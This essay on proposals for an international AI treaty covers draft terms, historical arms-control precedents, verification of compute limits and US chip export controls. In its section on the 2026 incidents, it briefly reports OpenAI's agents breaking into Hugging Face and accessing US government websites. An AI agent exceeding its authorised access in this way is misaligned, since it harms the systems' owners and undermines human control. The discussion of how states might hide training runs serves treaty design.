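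Article XII also applies to countries that never signed. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and the draft stretches self-defence to cover a training run. Few parliaments seem likely to ratify this.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would never expire. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and other countries would still be allowed to attack its projects afterwards. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they severely limit the right to withdraw.

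*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the rules for leaving an agreement as a design choice and considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent. START had a fifteen-year term, with a possible five-year extension, and either side could leave with six months' notice. A fixed term seems better suited to a technology with such uncertain risks, and governments would find it easier to accept.

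Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They also accept that there is no political will for the treaty. They suggest one possible path that starts with a joint declaration by the two presidents, moves on to confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits much later.

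The draft assumed that the models of August 2025 were too weak to do much dangerous research themselves. But in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. If they are right, a treaty would now need strict controls on the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

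### Narrower proposals

Other supporters ask for less. The best-known campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* counted more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign now lists over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

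The campaign reports that its workshop participants converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. A red line in these areas would forbid a result without limiting the amount of compute. In the usual version, developers would have to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability before releasing it.

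Few countries have such rules even at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments mostly regulate how people use AI, not what it can do. Across the twenty, it found one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capability. Governments can pass domestic bans without an international agreement, so the scarcity of these bans suggests that international deadlock is only part of the problem.

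Another group of proposals would create an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *International AI Institutions* describes several. Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues suggested a body that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted the UN to have its International Law Commission draft the founding treaty. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an agency that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would inspect its own developers, and members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries.

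Trager's version best addresses China's objection to foreign inspectors, because company secrets would stay with the national regulator. But it also requires each side to trust the other's regulator, which would be hard for Washington and Beijing. An agency would also still need a treaty, because governments would have to agree on the rules its inspectors enforce.

Some proposals would limit only the most dangerous development. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, combined this with licences for developers and criminal liability for executives. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which governments would promise to stop if their testing institutes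 found that loss of control was close. Governments would give up little by making this promise today, which makes the treaty easier to sign. But they would have to keep it when stopping meant giving up the most, and they would need tests good enough to show that loss of control was close.

A framework convention would openly postpone the difficult parts, with states adopting general aims first and adding detailed protocols later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests that a core group could start with a protocol on the gravest risks, supported by a political council, a scientific commission, an agency, a research laboratory and a way of settling disputes. All countries would eventually have to join.

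### Must the details come first?

Sceptics often object that nobody knows what technical terms an AI treaty would contain. Some supporters reply that such uncertainty has rarely stopped negotiators, because governments that share a clear aim can work out the rules as they talk, and many treaties let parties update technical rules after signing. Countries that tried to prevent nuclear war disagreed for decades about methods and ended up with separate treaties on testing, proliferation and missile numbers.

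On this view, the bigger danger is a treaty without an aim. In 2021 World Health Organization (WHO) members agreed that they needed a binding instrument on pandemics but wanted different things from it, including fairer access to vaccines, money for health systems and more reliable supply chains. The agreement they eventually adopted contains few firm duties, and its guidance on vaccine access and funding is either missing or non-binding, according to Chatham House.

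Other supporters point out that detailed drafts, such as MIRI's, already exist. They were told that governments will not adopt a text someone else wrote before the bargaining began. Another supporter compared the process to trade talks, in which countries start with a general wish to trade more and discover each other's limits as they negotiate. It is therefore too early to say that China or the United States "will never agree", because either might accept an unwelcome clause in exchange for something it wants. The same supporter accepted that some talks fail because the two sides' limits are incompatible.

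This answers the objection about details well, but it assumes that governments share an aim, and on AI they don't yet. Kratsios dismisses existential risk, and a negotiator who agrees with him will not concede much to reduce it. The details also matter more than in a trade deal. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would end frontier training, while a cap of 10^28 might change nothing for years. Two governments could therefore endorse "no unsafe superintelligence" and mean opposite policies.

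### What nuclear weapons suggest

Supporters often appeal to history. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Scher and colleagues are more careful, noting that a precedent shows a clause is politically possible but not that it will work for AI.

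The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards. It would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up later. It abstained when the proposal came to a vote that December, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

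Both governments said they wanted to prevent nuclear war, but the Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while Americans kept the knowledge of how to make one. Stalin would also have had to open a closed country to inspectors. An AI treaty would face a similar dispute, since China would have to accept limits while behind the United States. But the United States had a monopoly in 1946, and Chinese companies are now only months behind, so both countries have something to offer. MIRI's draft also keeps the veto that Baruch wanted to remove, which makes it more acceptable to both powers but harder to enforce against either.

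The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did much better. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the others agreed not to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, monitors over 700 declared facilities. Washington and Moscow could agree on the treaty during the Cold War because both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to more states and neither had to give up any warheads.

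The AI equivalent would be a deal in which the United States and China kept their frontier models and stopped everyone else from building any. They might well like this, and they could partly enforce it because only a few companies make advanced chips. But it would leave the two countries that do almost all frontier development free to continue. Nuclear material is also much easier to contain than a model, which anyone with the weights can copy.

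The NPT's record is good by the standards of arms control, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built its own. The world has so far survived these failures. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their reasoning an AI treaty would have to do better than the NPT.

START is closer to what supporters of an AI treaty want, because it made both superpowers cut their own arsenals. Negotiating it took nine years of intermittent talks, even though the rivals had roughly equal forces and were counting missiles. If talks on an AI treaty began today and moved at the same pace, the treaty would be ready in 2035.

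### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons, but it shows how little a ban can achieve without inspections. Agreement was fairly easy because the United States had already given up its own programme, both superpowers had nuclear weapons to rely on, and no country had to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

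Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their text in 2001. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that it did so partly because it thought the new measures would not verify compliance well enough. Biological research is hard to inspect because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention probably still does some good, since governments now deny weapons work and scientists cannot openly take part in it.

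Research on training methods resembles biology in that a small team can do it with ordinary equipment and it looks much like permitted work. Large training runs are different because they need big data centres. An AI treaty might therefore control compute fairly well but research badly.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging of the weapons treaties. When it opened for signature in 1993, the Cold War had ended, armies had come to regard gas as of limited use, and Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had shown what it did to civilians. Chemical companies helped design inspections that protected their trade secrets. The treaty took effect in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate. Members declared 97 production facilities, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

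AI companies worry about protecting their secrets, as chemical companies did, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections are a useful model. But chemical companies lost little when governments banned nerve gas because they didn't depend on selling it, whereas frontier models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. The convention has also been seriously violated, as when Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013. It handles challenge inspections better than MIRI's draft, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop them. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

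Inspections on this scale are rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two other major arms control agreements with them, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that when inspections prove too difficult, researchers tend to turn to norms, transparency and confidence-building measures instead, modest steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding.

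### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It limited the chemicals, mostly found in refrigerators and spray cans, that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the UN has ratified it. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites ozone as one case where states with very different world views dealt with a shared threat. It argues that perceiving a common danger may be enough to get rivals to negotiate.

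Ozone negotiators had more to work with. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which anyone with the right instruments could measure. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals responsible, expected to sell substitutes and came to support limits. American officials calculated that the benefits to their country from fewer skin cancers would exceed the cost of the limits, even if other countries did little. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and later a fund to help them do so. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

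AI has few of these advantages. Experts dispute the size of the danger, and nobody sells a safe substitute for a frontier model. The trade restrictions would carry over well, though, because countries without access to chips would have a strong reason to join. The protocol's way of developing over time would also carry over well. It began in 1985 as a general convention with no firm limits, an approach that framework proposals for AI copy. Its members can also vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them without ratification of a new text. A compute threshold would need a similar procedure to remain useful.

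### Does it take a crisis?

Many people who want a treaty suspect that governments will agree to one only after a disaster. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that a crisis can overcome vetoes and make inaction look worse than cooperation, but only for a limited time. The possible AI crises it lists include frozen financial markets and autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response.

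Chernobyl is the best example for those who think a binding AI agreement could be reached. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two binding conventions despite the Cold War. One required states to warn others of an accident, and the other set out how states would help one another afterwards. Neither limited what reactors a country could build.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 became the main forum for economic policy and regulators wrote the Basel III rules on bank capital. These were large changes, but Basel III is an international standard that countries put into their own law, not a treaty. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks but led to very little international action. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people and led to the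 weak pandemic agreement.

Chatham House concludes that a crisis does most to help countries reach agreement when it hurts all major powers equally, its cause is clear, experts have authority and suitable institutions already exist. Covid-19 met almost none of these conditions, since governments argued about its origin and the WHO had no enforcement power. The conditions explain the cases fairly well, but the cases are few and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they drew up the conditions.

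The older treaties give mixed support for the idea that a binding agreement could be reached. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and ten months later they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol came after an alarming discovery but before any disaster, and START came as relations improved, so a treaty does not always require a crisis. The agreements that did follow crises more often set rules for warning and coordination than limits on what states may do, and MIRI's draft consists mainly of limits.

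### The incidents of 2026

Last summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a modest test of the theory, and other incidents followed. Governments reacted. Aguirre reported that when the UN General Assembly opened in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week.

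His government chose a voluntary arrangement at home. On 29 September, company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, the same week it emerged that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of two US government agencies. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) pointed out that the text left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to punish anyone. The US and China also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, which is closer to the Chernobyl conventions than to a limit on training.

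The incidents have produced declarations, a voluntary code and a promise to share warnings, but no binding international rule. This is unsurprising under Chatham House's conditions, because the incidents killed nobody, mainly embarrassed American companies and gave China no comparable shock. It is still early, though governments agreed on binding rules within five months of Chernobyl.

Some campaigners think waiting for a worse incident is reckless. The activist Andrea Miotti argued against it in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), and the international lawyers Koh and Walton called for legal work to begin urgently in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026). Even those who expect a crisis to come before any agreement have reason to support preparing now. When Chernobyl exploded, the IAEA was almost thirty years old, so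 governments had somewhere to negotiate. If a serious AI accident happened this month, they would have a scientific panel that may not make recommendations and a Dialogue that next meets in May.

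## Could each side check that the other complies?

Governments could already check some promises about AI, but they can't yet check a limit on what developers train in their data centres, which is central to most draft treaties. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that a few years of serious work could make this possible. The checks don't have to be perfect. In the game described earlier, mutual restraint held once a cheater had a one-in-three chance of getting caught.

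Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. For a limit on training, it would have four steps. Each government declares its AI chips and data centres and what it uses them for. The other side then confirms the list, works out what the declared chips are really running, and searches for undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem in much the same way. It points out that a cheater will choose whichever step is easiest to beat, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a government can hide another one.

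All four steps depend on counting chips, because the alternatives are harder to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up almost no space.

### Declaring the chips and confirming the list

A list of who owns large clusters of chips, and where, is only mildly sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A declaration of how the chips are used is much more sensitive, because it would include model weights, training data and code, which a rival would like to steal.

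The list is easiest to confirm for new chips. TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow every chip, or a random sample, from the factory to a data centre, using cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers. This would reveal who buys how many chips but nothing about the models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider such tracking technically sufficient today but leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles.

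Tracking chips from the factory would not cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips leave few records, and governments may refuse to declare chips in military data centres.

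On-site inspectors could count the chips in a declared building and, as nuclear inspectors do, check for tampering and look for hidden rooms. Inspections need little new technology, but inspectors would see the layout of the site and anything secret that shares it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, finds the START treaties encouraging because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust, but he expects trouble over military sites. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which governments could start doing now without negotiating.

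Governments could also practise verification before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying out methods on exported American chips, where they would help to enforce existing controls. It rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established but somewhat invasive. A less intrusive check is to compare a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business.

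### What are the declared chips running?

A correct count of chips doesn't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Power and network use give a rough idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates. This method exposes few secrets and works now, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and no published study has measured how often power data alone would raise a false alarm.

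Security features inside the chips would provide the most complete information. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep a signed record of every job. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. Some leading chips already support this, and Harack and colleagues think governments could extend its use quickly.

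Baker and colleagues are more sceptical, and they have better evidence on this point. Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust chips designed by Huawei. Ansari cites an estimate that better features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

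Devices installed beside the chips avoid some of these problems. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between servers, while sensors record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. If an operator secretly ran a second job, the declared one would seem unusually slow or use too much electricity. Both sides could inspect the devices, which can be made without the most advanced factories and can often be added to existing data centres.

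Harack and colleagues say that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. That estimate is probably too optimistic for a worldwide system, and they acknowledge open questions about its cost and difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that the best taps require changes to hardware packaged with the chips, and that precise monitoring could need millions of sensors. Even then, a small job could go undetected within the margin of error. Funding has been modest. One leading family of devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler design that records traffic only where a data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence it produces.

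Inspectors could also repeat parts of the declared work. During training, the developer would hand over short digital fingerprints of its data, code and saved copies of the model. These reveal nothing by themselves, but they stop the developer from substituting other files later. Inspectors would then repeat random stretches of the training run on trusted computers to see whether the results roughly match. This would expose a developer that declared a medical model and trained something else, but it would miss a run that was never declared. A skilled cheat might also forge convincing records, so Baker and colleagues want further tests for fakes.

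Repeating the work requires the real weights and code. Harack and colleagues would put them in a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard, and that releases only the test results. This partly answers China's objection to giving third parties access to model weights, because no inspector would see them. But Beijing and OpenAI would each have to send weights into a building that engineers from the other country helped to design. A realistic plan for such a building still needs research.

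If all these methods fail, inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power. This check is reliable and exposes few secrets, but the owner loses all use of the chips.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Each side can search for the other's data centres by satellite without permission. This works well for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every such site in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The main clue is cooling, because a building with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or water chillers that look out of place on a building that size. A building with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

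Electricity records have the same weakness and also require help from the power company. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a 0.1 MW data centre. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for data centres because they too draw a steady load day and night.

These figures apply only if nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000. They say their 10 MW limit rests on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. A state could build underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that nobody had seriously studied how easy underwater sites would be to detect. Baker and colleagues observe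 that few companies know how to build them, so a project might be discovered through its builders.

Locating a data center doesn't show who uses it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret deals. This makes users hard to identify even in the United States, where researchers can consult permits and company documents.

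### Employees and spies

People who work on AI may report violations that satellites cannot detect. The published lists of contributors to well-known models run from 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. A whistleblower programme would let all these workers report to inspectors confidentially, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. Both methods can uncover cheating at any of the four steps and could start with little preparation, but they may expose company secrets unless the two sides agree on a narrow list of questions.

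They fail if the cheater picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely, which is easier in an authoritarian state. Barnett thinks the small number of researchers who can advance the frontier offers some protection, since others might notice if several disappeared into a secret project. This protection will weaken as AI does more of the research.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its cooperation by intercepting messages, recruiting sources and breaking into networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from intelligence agencies. But they may be unwilling to show other countries their evidence, and spying can damage the trust that an agreement needs.

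Several weak detection methods can be useful together. To take invented numbers, if three independent methods each had a one-in-five chance of revealing a hidden site, at least one would succeed about 49% of the time. Real methods are rarely fully independent, because the same secret police could silence whistleblowers, coach interviewees and catch spies.

### How large would a hidden training run be?

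Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but perhaps only 4×10^14 in a real training run. A run at the treaty's threshold would therefore take 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14), or 2.5×10^11, chip-seconds.

A cheater would need about 32,000 chips to finish the run in 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would use 45 MW. Finishing in a year would take only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $960 million for the 90-day run and $240 million for the year-long run, amounts many governments could afford.

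Satellites should detect the fast run if nobody disguises the building. The slow run is barely above the 10 MW limit, and spreading it over two years would take it well below. Both are small by the industry's standards. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so it could finish the run in about two days. A declared data centre would be a good place to cheat, because two days is about half a percent of its annual capacity and sensors accurate to within 1% could miss it.

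A stricter compute limit gives more protection in principle but is much harder for other countries to check, because breaking it takes fewer chips and less power. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals with numerical bans, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Breaking the loosest ban within 90 days would take about 320,000 chips and 450 MW, which would be very hard to hide. Breaking the strictest, in the MIRI draft, would take about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt.

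### The same capability for less compute

MIRI's draft assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which weakens any fixed compute limit over time. More recent estimates mostly show a faster decline, but they vary enormously.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to match a given model falls about tenfold a year. He put an 80% chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how many chips a 90-day training run would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

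| Years from now | If compute needs fall threefold a year | If they fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 32,000 chips, 45 MW |
| 1 | 11,000 chips, 15 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW |
| 2 | 3,600 chips, 5 MW | 320 chips, 0.45 MW |
| 3 | 1,200 chips, 1.7 MW | 32 chips, 0.045 MW |

The run falls below 10 MW after about sixteen months at the threefold rate and after eight months at the tenfold rate. Across Ho's whole range, the time varies from less than five months to a little over two years. A cheater who could wait a year would need only a quarter of the chips in each row.

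Other estimates don't narrow the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and got a median of about tenfold, but the results ran from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got its 60-fold figure by tracking which model reached each level of capability with the least compute.

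Hidden runs may improve more slowly than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the measured gains come from a few inventions that help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison that Ho describes, a newer model design was 6 times as efficient as an old one at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. A cheater limited to a few hundred chips might miss part of that benefit. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any run a treaty would ban.

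Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models. This would help a cheater, who could train a small model on the answers of a larger one that someone else had paid to build. Tenfold a year seems reasonable for planning, but negotiators should not write that or any other fixed rate into a treaty. Because the rate is uncertain, it would be better to tighten limits by vote, as the Montreal Protocol does, although each reduction would make violations harder to detect.

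This makes the slow arrival of new chips look worse. The estimate that Ansari cites for developing and spreading secure chips starts at five and a half years. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold, even at the slower rate of threefold a year. Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably cannot keep any particular capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while people prepare defences against them. MIRI proposes restricting the research as well, which is even harder to check.

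### Ways around a compute limit

A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once the weights are public, a cluster too small to appear on any register is enough to run the model or train it further.

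Developers can also divide a training run among many small sites. Under MIRI's draft, clusters of up to 16 H100s need not register, so the 32,000 chips in the example could be split among 2,000 sites that each looked legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to watch for unusual traffic, although he thinks a competent state might evade these measures. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme assuming, pessimistically, that such distributed training will work well, so they want checks at small data centres too. Someone would still have to buy the chips and staff the sites, so chip records and whistleblowers would probably be more useful here than satellites.

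Gains made after the main training run are another problem. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into refining a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also do better when they run for longer, and a limit on training doesn't cover that computing. Negotiators can cap the later training separately, as MIRI's draft does, but limiting how long people run a model would mean monitoring everyday use. That monitoring may be manageable if dangerous results require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching, but not if a few chips are enough.

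### Which promises can governments check?

Harack and colleagues rated how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort, counted from when governments start the work. They considered joint projects already verifiable, because members can see what their shared institution does with the money and chips. They also considered promises to share chips or knowledge about risks verifiable, as long as the sender can tolerate some misuse. They rated rules on computing in data centres "no" for 2025 and "yes" after five years, and a joint system for detecting AI emergencies "no" for 2025 and "maybe" after five years.

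A promise to do something is generally easier to check than a promise not to. A developer that says it tested a certain model before release can let inspectors confirm that one claim. If it says it has trained no larger model, inspectors have to account for all its known chips and search for any it hasn't disclosed.

Some promises are nearly impossible to check even with full cooperation. Barnett calls proving that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and any of them could survive. Promises about cyberweapons are similarly hard to check, because a government can develop and store them in secret and victims often cannot tell who used them. Inspectors also cannot confirm that a model is safe while experts disagree about how to measure safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore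 uses training compute as a stand-in, although it describes judging each model's safety case as preferable.

A promise to keep weapons under human control is among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's degree of independence depends on software that its owner can replace after they leave. They might confirm that a control room has an operator with a button to approve each strike, but not that the operator would have time to think or that commanders would keep the button in a war. Inspections would also require an army to show a rival how its weapons work. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen faces the same difficulties.

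## How far can export controls govern AI?

Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad. The United States has used them since 2022 to limit China's access to AI chips. The controls don't require China's consent, so they avoid most of the problems that make a treaty hard. They have kept China short of hardware, but no chip rule has required a developer in either country to test a model or withhold one.

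### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nearly every leading AI chip depends on a few companies in the United States and its partners. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips, using software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. The factories rely on chip-printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands and on other tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China has its own firms at most of these stages, but its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, lacks ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government has never allowed their sale to China.

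American export controls can reach a chip made in Taiwan through a foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made items produced with certain American technology or equipment. TSMC could need an American licence to make a chip for a Chinese customer, even if no part of the chip ever entered the United States, because its factory uses American tools. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that in December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this approach to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to chipmaking tools that foreign companies build for China. For some of those tools, the department also dropped the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American parts. A company that ignored these rules could lose access to American tools and software.

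The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export control system. Exporters apply to it for licences, and it usually consults the State, Defense and Energy departments before deciding. An application will almost certainly fail if the policy for the item is a "presumption of denial", but may succeed under "case-by-case review". BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology. Its quickest tool is an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one American company that it now needs a licence.

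Enforcement depends heavily on sellers, who must check their customers and face fines or prison if they knowingly supply a prohibited buyer. BIS's own enforcement budget is small, equal to the price of about 4,000 chips at $30,000 each. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS had asked Congress to raise it from $122 million to $301 million.

### Three years of rules, then reversals

The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower chip-to-chip connections, which put them just outside the limits. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

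BIS now measures chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,400. But the H20 has plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running models than one would expect from its score.

The most far-reaching controls came in the last days of Joe Biden's administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the three-tier plan mentioned earlier, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and covered model weights for the first time. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule would have barred companies from exporting the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models to China or Russia, and outside the top tier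 only companies from top-tier countries could have stored them. Open-weight models were exempt. In May 2025 Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales there. BIS conveyed such requirements by "is informed" letter, a method that HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as increasingly common. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were questioning Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it.

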